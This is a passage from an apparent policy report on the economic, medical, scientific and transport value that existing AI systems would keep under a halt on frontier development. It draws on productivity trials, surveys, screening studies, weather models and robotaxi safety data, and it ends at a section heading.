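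A capable model does not necessarily save programmers time. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks from projects they already worked on. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected to be faster.

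METR ran another trial from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges include no effect. METR calls the results unreliable, mainly because developers who expected the most from AI declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The true gain is probably larger than the measured one because these developers and tasks were left out.

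If so, capability mattered a great deal in programming. The same developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it within about a year, and a freeze in spring 2025 would have left them with tools that slowed them down. Writers of short business documents were already benefiting by early 2023. The remaining value therefore depends partly on which jobs the frozen models could already do well.

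Developers' own estimates are much higher than METR's measurements. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), respondents' median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and they said it had made them three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the first trial.

### Time saved that never reached the pay slip

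The largest study outside the laboratory found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations that chatbots could affect strongly, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. Workers who used chatbots had fared no differently from similar workers who did not, and the estimates rule out an average effect above 2%. The same was true of daily users and of workers who reported large productivity gains.

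Output may still have risen, because employees who get more done may not earn more for it within two years. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. Chatbot users were more likely to move into new occupations. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but so few people moved that the average did not change.

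A similar gap shows up in software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Releases evidently depend on more than writing code. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it.

National statistics may be starting to show productivity gains from AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, Imas at first reported that the gains found in individual studies were not yet visible in aggregate data. In the March 2026 update, after a large upward revision to the figures, Imas says that signs of AI productivity gains have appeared but cautions that this is not the final word.

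### What happens when people lose access

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned in late April. The block created an unplanned test, because economists could compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere in Europe through their public activity on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two business days of the ChatGPT ban and then recovered. They later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered over 36,000 users. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers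 produced more in the first days of the ban, perhaps because they no longer had to find and correct ChatGPT's mistakes.

That paper covers only four working days, a short time in software development. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers all four weeks of the ban, the eight weeks before it and the four weeks after, for 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, changes to code and proposed contributions. Developers also took up fewer new programming languages. Novices lost the most productivity, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding unless their initial burst of independent work soon ended.

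Italian programmers would probably have lost much more than 6.4% if all such tools had vanished. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, still worked during the ban, and guides to bypassing the block soon appeared online. The figure therefore measures how much better a 2023 chatbot was than the next best option. Programmers also had more use for chatbots than most workers did.

People can keep some of the benefit after losing the tool. When the customer-support assistant broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they got it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond take this as evidence that the agents had learned from it. METR's developers were much less willing to go back to working without AI, which one compared to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. An assistant that suggests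 a reply teaches its user something each time, while an agent that does the whole job may teach very little, so losing the newest tools could hurt more than losing the old ones did.

### What users would want in exchange

Surveys offer a more direct way to value the assistants. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month in exchange for a payment. Each person saw one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve gives the average value.

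In March 2026 the average was $124.50 a month. The calculation of the total is then short:

$124.50 × 115 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

The median was about $11, so half of all users would have given up every AI chatbot for a month for about that amount or less. The total depends heavily on a minority who value the tools highly. Based on the published median and average, capping each user's value at $100 a month would reduce the average to about $39 and the total to about $53 billion. The method also biases the total downward, because it treats $500 as the limit for the 12% of respondents who turned down that amount.

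The answers are hypothetical, and people who fill in online surveys may like AI more than other users do. The question also covers only one month, and the loss from going without for a year might be more than twelve times as large because people cannot put off their tasks for that long. The estimate leaves out harm to others and the profits of AI companies.

Estimates of the total consumer surplus from AI have risen quickly. Collis calculated a surplus of $97 billion for 2024, from 82.3 million users at $98 a month each. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article by Collis and Brynjolfsson that compares this with about $7 billion in American revenue for the main suppliers. In July 2025 the average was still $98 a month, but there were 99 million users, which raised the total to $116 billion. The newest figure, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is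 generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a freeze would have done. If capability had stopped rising in July 2025, and users had still grown to 115 million by the following March but valued the tools at only $98 a month, the total would have reached $136 billion instead of $172 billion. This assumes that the whole rise in value per user came from better models, which is pessimistic because people also learn to get more out of a tool they already have. Between March and July 2026, value per user fell slightly even though developers kept releasing stronger models, and all of the growth in total value came from new users. Value per user may have fallen because later users care less about AI than early adopters do.

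### How much room adoption still has

By late 2025, 56% of American adults used generative AI, according to surveys by Alexander Bick and colleagues, but it supported only 1% to 7% of working hours. Businesses are behind individuals, with 22% of firms in the US Census Bureau's survey reporting that they used AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year before. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

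Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expected this pattern. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the diffusion of those products through the economy. Diffusion can go only as fast as people and institutions adapt, because companies have to retrain staff, change procedures and satisfy regulators. Companies move even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories around many small motors.

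If that is right, the value of existing models would keep growing for years after a halt. The Danish survey suggests how much. About 7% of workers in the exposed occupations used a chatbot daily in workplaces that did nothing to promote them. Where employers encouraged their use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 28% did, and 19% saved more than an hour a day. All of these workers were using 2024 models. The comparison probably exaggerates what encouragement can achieve, because employers are more likely to promote a tool that already suits the work.

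A freeze might even speed up this kind of change. Today, an insurance company that reorganises its claims department around one model has to wonder whether next year's model will make the effort obsolete. If it knew the model would stay the same for ten years, it could plan around the model's faults and spread the cost of reorganising over that period.

But adoption depends partly on capability. METR's returning developers began refusing to give up AI only after the tools improved, and many firms that don't use AI may be waiting until they can trust it with long tasks. Using chatbots also requires much less reorganization than using electric motors did, since anyone with a browser can start. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more reassuring about uses that already work but have not yet spread than about uses that still fail too often.

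*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, comes close to a frozen-capability forecast, though he did not present it as one. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the American economy, and that companies would find it worthwhile to use for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He averaged the results of the customer-support and writing experiments to estimate that AI would save 27% of labour costs on each task. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so this is a saving of about 14.4% of the total. Multiplying that by 4.6% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% after ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year, the figure that Humlum and Vestergaard quote.

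Acemoglu's forecast assumes that savings stay at the level achieved with models from 2020 to early 2023. It would be too low for a halt in 2026, because the models still available would be better and could handle more tasks. But he thought even 0.66% might be too high, since the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check.

### A worked estimate

A simpler calculation makes it easier to see what drives the result:

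G = h × s × r

G is the gain in output, h is the share of working hours in which people use AI, s is the share of those hours that AI saves, and r is the share of the saved time that turns into output people value.

This estimate uses 4% for h, the middle of the range of 1% to 7%. It uses 25% for s, which is between the time savings of about 13% in customer support (where workers solved 15% more problems per hour) and 40% in the writing experiment. The evidence for r is much thinner. Most Danish users said they put saved time into other work, which would suggest about 85% if they put all of it there and the work was worth doing. The software study suggests about a sixth, because releases rose by 30% when activity rose by up to 180%. The estimate uses 50% for r, which is a guess between these two figures.

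The central estimate is then 4% × 25% × 50% = 0.5% of output. In an American economy of about $30 trillion, that is $150 billion a year. If adoption doubled and nothing else changed, it would be $300 billion. The table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Gain at today's adoption | Gain at double the adoption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% | 1.00% |
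| Hours assisted: 1% | 0.13% | 0.25% |
| Hours assisted: 7% | 0.88% | 1.75% |
| Time saved: 13% | 0.26% | 0.52% |
| Time saved: 40% | 0.80% | 1.60% |
| Turned into output: one-sixth | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| Turned into output: 85% | 0.85% | 1.70% |

The number of hours adds the most uncertainty, because its highest plausible value is seven times its lowest. The share turned into output varies about fivefold and the time saved about threefold. The gain at today's adoption is about $7 billion a year with every input at its low value and about $700 billion with every input at its high value, so the $150 billion estimate is misleading without that range.

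A freeze would most directly affect the time saved, which varies least of the three inputs. The other two depend largely on how people and companies organise their work, which could keep improving for years during a freeze. A freeze would also eventually limit the hours of use, since people will not use AI for work it does badly.

Doubling adoption may not double the gain, because people tend to start with the tasks where AI helps most. If AI saved only 15% of the time on the second 4% of hours, the total would be 0.8% instead of 1%. The formula also values a saved hour at an hour's average output, although some of that output comes from machines and buildings, which AI does not speed up. Counting only labour's share of output, roughly 60%, lowers the central estimate to 0.3% at today's adoption and 0.6% at double that. The second figure is close to Acemoglu's, but this is only weak support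 for his forecast, because both rely on the same two experiments.

METR's first trial complicates any estimate like this. If AI slowed all assisted work as much as it slowed those developers' tasks, the gain would be negative. People may keep using a tool that wastes their time, since the developers did not notice that it had slowed them down. The formula is also not well suited to agents, because a survey of assisted hours may miss most of what an agent does if it works overnight, when nobody is at work.

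The consumer surplus of $183 billion is about the same size as the central estimate for output. The similarity is mostly a coincidence, and the two figures overlap, since nearly half of the people in the March 2026 survey used AI for work.

### Whether companies would keep serving old models

All of this assumes that someone keeps running the models. Developers now retire old models fairly quickly, mainly because newer ones are better and often cheaper to run. A halt would remove that reason. Some customers also want to keep old models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many customers complained that it brought GPT-4o back for subscribers within days.

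A developer that could no longer build better models would lose its growth prospects and probably many of its investors, but it would also lose its largest expense. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $2 billion went to serving customers and most of the rest to research and training. Revenue that year was around $3.7 billion, which more than covered the computing used to serve customers.

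DeepSeek has published the most detailed figures on serving costs. In February 2025 its roughly 1,800 chips cost about $87,000 a day at a rental price of $2 an hour each, and they produced 168 billion tokens of answers a day. Even if the whole cost is assigned to the answers, that is about 52 cents per million tokens. A redrafted letter of 500 tokens costs about a fortieth of a cent, so ten a day would cost the company 8 cents a month. DeepSeek calculated that charging its full R1 price for all traffic would have earned it $562,000 a day. It earned much less because its app and website were free, but charging full price for less than a sixth of the traffic would have covered the cost of the chips.

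These costs exclude staff. Larger models cost more to run, and long reasoning costs far more. At the same rental price, with chips running at half their top speed, the 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP that o3 may have used on a single puzzle would cost between $1,100 and $11,000. Companies could easily cover the cost of generating letters, but they would keep offering the most expensive reasoning only to customers who paid for it.

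Free access is more likely to disappear than the models themselves. Three-quarters of the users whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed in March 2026 had no paid subscription, and investors expecting growth have been helping to cover the cost of serving them. A company without such investors might show more advertisements, set tighter limits, or give free users a smaller model. If it charged everyone $20 a month, most people would probably leave. In an earlier survey by Collis, only 42% of users would have refused $20 to give up AI for a month, and people generally ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

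Competition should keep prices down. Any hosting company can run Kimi K2.6 or another open-weight model, so the owner of a slightly better closed model could not charge much more. Chips bought for training would mostly be free to answer users' questions, and the added capacity should also keep prices down. A cap on chip production could eventually push prices up again.

Some developers might still go bankrupt because they borrowed or promised large sums on the assumption of growth. Their models would probably still be available afterward. The satellite phone company Iridium spent around $5 billion on its network, filed for bankruptcy in 1999 and came close to destroying its satellites. New owners bought the business for about $25 million, and it still operates today. The satellites were already in orbit, and running the network cost far less than building it had.

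The creditors of an AI company would have much the same reason to sell a popular chat model instead of deleting it. They might not find a buyer for a model with few customers, such as one adapted for a particular trade. Business customers sometimes protect themselves against losing software by using escrow, in which a third party holds a copy and releases it if the supplier fails. A law could require escrow for the weights of exempted models, with the copy going to another licensed operator.

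## Judging the benefits of specialised systems in medicine, science, weather and transport

Surveys of chat users and measures of economic output miss much of the benefit of specialised systems. A cancer found a year earlier or a crash avoided barely shows up in either, so each field needs its own measure. Trials and operational records are better evidence than test scores, which often don't predict how well a system works in a hospital ward or on a busy street.

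### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers tested whether AI software could pick out the ones that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

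*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) brings together the trial's three analyses. Reading with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. That is about 75 extra cancers among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and an early analysis found the same rate of false alarms in both groups.

Finding more cancers does not prove that women are better off, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm and the software might have missed others that mattered. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without (about 93). The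 researchers designed the trial to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher. The best estimate was 12% lower, but the uncertainty range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, just inside the limit. The trial therefore rules out a large increase in interval cancers but does not establish a reduction.

None of the analyses measured unnecessary treatment or deaths from breast cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, argues that the benefit is probably real, since most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The workload saving also depends on how many radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the United States only one usually does, so there is no second reading to save.

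*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software as a convolutional neural network, a long-established design for recognising images, so it did not need a frontier model. More capable software might not help much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* finds that the newer version of one product gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. But both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are the ones radiologists miss. Rival products reach almost the same overall accuracy, so the paper suggests that accuracy may have reached a plateau and that the remaining task is to combine software and radiologists well.

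### A sepsis alert that disappointed

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before anyone had evaluated it independently.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not, where guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%.

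The alerts were even less useful than you would expect from that number, because sepsis occurred in only 7% of stays. The model caught 33% of those cases and wrongly flagged 17% of the other patients. In every 1,000 stays, that is about 23 correct alerts and 158 false ones, so only about one alert in eight was right.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the problem to Epic's training data. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis cases and dated the onset from when a doctor intervened. The model therefore learned to predict cases that doctors had already noticed. A much larger model trained on the same records would probably have the same fault.

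Epic's 2022 replacement is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, and it scored between 82% and 92% on the same measure. When they set it to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and staff have to deal with every alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that its accuracy was 86% for whole hospital stays but 62% for individual scores, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

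The benefit of a different alert, called TREWS, depends heavily on the staff. In a study of five hospitals, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. The study did not randomise how fast clinicians responded, so part of the difference may come from the patients or the wards.

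### Why radiologists are still in demand

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. Nine years later American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists' average pay had risen to $520,000, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Plenty of AI software is available. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 AI medical devices, and Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* puts radiology's share at about three-quarters.

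Most of these products do one task on one kind of scan, such as checking a chest scan for nodules. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans were not in the training data. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, partly because one software fault could harm thousands of patients.

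Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, it took up 36% of radiologists' time. The share is probably higher for a typical radiologist, because the study also counted teaching, meals and procedures that many radiologists never perform. Faster reading can also increase demand for scans. After one Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 98% more productive at reading CT scans within a year, and nobody lost their job. Between 2000 and 2008, the amount of imaging American doctors ordered per insured patient rose by 60%.

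Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, explains the high pay with a simple model. If AI is cheap and can finish a case alone, most of the income goes to whoever owns the scarce opportunities to use it. If every case still needs a person, the income goes to people. Rules like Aguirre's, which discourage autonomy, would keep more occupations dependent on people but do less to relieve shortages. *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (Issue Number One, 2026) reports that AI is not yet working fast enough to ease radiologists' heavy workloads.

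Earlier mammography software shows the risk of judging a system by its test results. It did well in trials, and in 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for its use. But a study of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002 found that the clinics using the software performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. American clinics were still using it on about 74% of mammograms in 2010, and Medicare did not stop the extra payments until 2018.

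Using good software can also change how doctors work without it. In a trial Sánchez reviews, AI that highlights growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients found to have a precancerous growth from 40% to 55%. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors working without the software found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the centres adopted it and 22% a few months later. The comparison was not randomised, so the drop may reflect a change in the patients. If the effect is real, a hospital that had to switch its software off would find growths in fewer patients for a while than if it had never bought it.

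General-purpose models seem better at open-ended diagnosis when tested alone than when doctors use them. Fifty American doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors might learn to use a frozen model better, so some of the benefit may be possible without a newer one.

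### What AlphaFold changed in biology

A protein's shape determines what it does, and finding one shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the protein's sequence. Its free database holds over 200 million predictions, and more than 3 million people in 190 countries have used it, according to Semafor's *Google's biology tool 'revolutionized science'* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Impact stories* claims that the database has potentially saved hundreds of millions of years of research. That assumes scientists would otherwise have worked out all these shapes by experiment, when they had worked out only around 130,000 in about fifty years.

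Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions to decide which proteins to study, to guess how proteins fit together, and to speed up experiments. Researchers must turn an experiment's raw measurements into a three-dimensional model, which is easier if they start from a similar shape. AlphaFold gives them a starting shape even for proteins unlike any whose structure was already known.

Two large studies of AlphaFold's effect on research seem to disagree. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than other structural biologists but published only 2.5% more papers. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the total number of experimental structures hardly changed. Both findings can be true if the most productive researchers were also the quickest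 to adopt AlphaFold, and Hill and Stein cite evidence that they were. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, which reduces this bias but may not remove it. Google DeepMind supported their study, as Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science* acknowledges.

Hill and Stein also measured the effect on the rest of biology. Of 570,000 well-documented proteins, only 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so its predictions added far more to what scientists knew about the other 92%. Basic research on that 92% then grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on the 8%. This shows that scientists changed what they studied, though some of the new work may have replaced work on familiar proteins. Early drug research showed no similar shift in the first three years, but the data were noisy and left out companies' unpublished work.

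### Drugs designed with AI

Some drugs designed with AI are well into human trials. The most advanced is probably zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that had succeeded in two phase 3 trials by the start of 2026. Phase 3 is normally the last stage before a company asks for approval. Its developers, Nimbus and Schrödinger, found the molecule mainly by simulating the physics of how molecules bind, with help from machine learning, so it is debatable whether AI designed it.

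Rentosertib has a better claim, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose which protein to target and to design the molecule. In a 12-week phase 2a trial, 71 patients with a disease that scars the lungs took the drug or a placebo. By the end, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 ml more air on average, while the placebo group could breathe out 20 ml less. The result, published in 2025, is promising, but the highest-dose group had only 18 people.

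In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 molecules discovered with AI had passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That success rate was well above the industry's usual one. Four out of ten had passed phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, and this was about average. AI seems to be helping chemists make safer molecules, but it is not yet clear that it helps them choose the right biological target. Better models might help with that, but so might more experiments on human disease.

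### Weather forecasts without the physics

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and repeatedly solves equations for the wind, heat and moisture in each. A learned model replaces the equations with patterns from past weather. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead:

X(t + 6 h) = f(X(t), X(t − 6 h))

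A neural network trained on 39 years of weather records predicts the weather from 227 numbers, such as temperature and wind speed at different heights, for each of about a million points around the globe. The network uses each prediction as the input for the next, and 40 steps produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on a single AI chip.

GraphCast's developers reported in 2023 that it beat the main physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 measures. ECMWF, which supplies forecasts to dozens of national weather services, then built its own learned model, AIFS, and began running it operationally in February 2025. In July it added a version that makes about fifty slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is. ECMWF reported improvements of up to 20% over physics-based models on some measures, including tropical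 cyclone tracks, and said that each forecast used about a thousandth of the energy.

ECMWF still runs its physics-based model alongside AIFS. The physics-based model can show more local detail because its grid is about 9 km, compared with about 30 km for AIFS. AIFS also depends on the physics-based model, because each forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with that model. The records used to train AIFS were made the same way. The energy comparison leaves out this shared work.

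Learned models also have trouble with weather more extreme than anything in their training data. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that ECMWF's physics-based model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than several leading learned models did. Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all strong hurricanes from a model's training data and found that it then underestimated the strongest ones, although it did much better when the data included similar storms from another ocean. Forecasters therefore still need physics-based models when deciding whether to evacuate a coast.

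The most ambitious public use so far was in India. Farmers there need to know when the monsoon will start, because seedlings can die if a long dry spell follows the first rain. In summer 2025 the agriculture ministry texted forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks ahead. Researchers produced the forecasts by combining historical rainfall records with AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM model. The forecasts correctly predicted a pause of about three weeks in the monsoon's progress. In telephone surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their plans, for example by sowing at a different time.

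The surveys had no comparison group, so they can't show whether the farmers earned more. An earlier trial in 250 villages in Telangana provides better evidence that such forecasts are useful. Burlig and colleagues gave some villages a monsoon forecast made without a neural network. Farmers who learned that the rain would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on seed and fertiliser. Learned models could help mainly by making forecasts like this accurate and cheap enough to use in many more places.

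### Robotaxis

Waymo has published the most detailed safety record of any robotaxi company. Kusano and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same four cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

The comparison required some judgement. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, whereas many human drivers never report theirs to the police, so the researchers adjusted the human figures upward. They also gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would have a crash rate below that average and closer to Waymo's. The researchers all worked for Waymo, though their paper passed peer review and the crash reports are public.

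Serious crashes were so rare that the uncertainty range for the 85% runs from 39% to 99%. Deaths are even rarer, at about 1.26 per 100 million miles on American roads, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one over the distance in the study. In 2016 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

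Insurance claims are consistent with the crash data. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 26. But neither study captures everything that matters to a city. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses, and later that month many of its cars blocked junctions in San Francisco when a power cut turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's record also doesn't apply to other companies. Cruise, its main rival, lost its Californian permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

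### Captions, translation and reading aids

Captions, machine translation and text-to-speech rarely appear in debates about AI restrictions, though some people rely on them every day. In a 2015 review, the psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher found more than 100 studies in which captions improved viewers' comprehension, attention or memory. People had written most of those captions, and automatic ones are less reliable for some speakers. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from five large companies. On average it got 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but some are harder to notice. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper invented phrases in about 1% of recordings, and somewhat more often for people with a language disorder, such as one caused by a stroke.

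The quality of machine translation varies with the language. Taira and colleagues (2021) had native speakers check Google Translate's versions of common hospital discharge instructions. The translations kept the meaning 94% of the time in Spanish but only 55% in Armenian. An imperfect translation may help a patient who would otherwise get nothing in her own language, but a mistranslated dose could be dangerous.

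Text-to-speech software has modest but well-documented benefits. A 2018 analysis by Wood and colleagues combined 22 studies of pupils with reading difficulties and found that hearing a text read aloud improved comprehension by 0.35 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 64th percentile of the group. Most of those studies used voices far less natural than today's.

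Captioning and reading aloud need only specialised systems, but blind people also benefit from general ones. In 2023 the app Be My Eyes began using GPT-4 to describe photographs. A specialised program can read the label on a tin, but app users can also ask which of three tins would go with rice. Under the restrictions, that service would depend on an exemption for existing models.

### Harms that would continue

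Restricting frontier systems would do little about several harms that people already blame on AI. *Keep the Future Human* is optimistic about permitted AI, but it predicts that scams, deepfakes, addictive feeds and job losses will continue even if nobody builds anything more powerful.

Software that copies a voice from a short recording is small and widely available. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants, including the finance chief, were deepfakes. Most of the recommendation systems behind feeds that keep people scrolling would need no approval even under the MIRI draft. A restriction could make these feeds more compelling if companies moved engineers and chips from frontier research into advertising.

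Face recognition is an older technology that can do serious harm when people trust it too much. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a security camera image. Some harmful systems are barely AI. An American program that selected patients for extra care used past medical spending to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program was less likely to select Black patients. Sánchez reports a simulation in which measuring illness directly raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

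Existing laws cover parts of each problem.

| Harm | Laws that apply | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and deepfakes | Fraud is a crime almost everywhere; American rules restrict AI voices in robocalls, and the Take It Down Act makes platforms remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid request | Many scammers are anonymous or abroad |
| Engagement-driven feeds | The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess risks and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling | Users have to choose the alternative, and the United States has no equivalent federal law |
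| Surveillance | The EU's AI Act bans building face databases by indiscriminate scraping and limits live face recognition by police; Illinois requires consent before companies collect face scans | Police exceptions in Europe; no general federal law in the United States |
| Biased decisions | European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions; American civil rights and credit laws prohibit discrimination whether or not a computer is involved | People often don't know that software affected the decision |
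| Displaced workers | American law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs | Nothing for people whom employers never hire |

The last gap may matter most for young people. Garicano cites payroll data in which early-career employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a basic income or a share in public assets for displaced workers, and royalties for people whose work was used as training data. To counter scams and manipulation, it suggests labels showing where a video came from, liability for developers whose systems impersonate people, and a legal duty for assistants to put their users first. Legislators could adopt any of these measures with or without a halt.

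### What the successes have in common

In each of the clearest successes, people could check the software's answers against something that happened later. Doctors can compare a mammogram reading with later cancer diagnoses, and forecasters can compare a ten-day forecast with the weather that followed. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson similarly think AlphaFold worked because it addressed a clearly defined bottleneck for which data already existed. The sepsis model had no such clear target, since doctors disagree about when sepsis begins.

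The data usually came from decades of public work. Scientists began depositing structures in the Protein Data Bank in 1971, and weather services had been collecting observations for much longer. Each success also needed an organisation that could act on the result. Sweden could run its trial inside a national screening programme, and India's agriculture ministry already had a way to send messages to millions of farmers. Hospitals that bought the sepsis alert often had nobody free to respond to two dozen false alarms for each real case. Governments that want more from permitted AI could therefore start by paying for better records, independent trials and enough staff to use the results.

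## Weighing what would be given up

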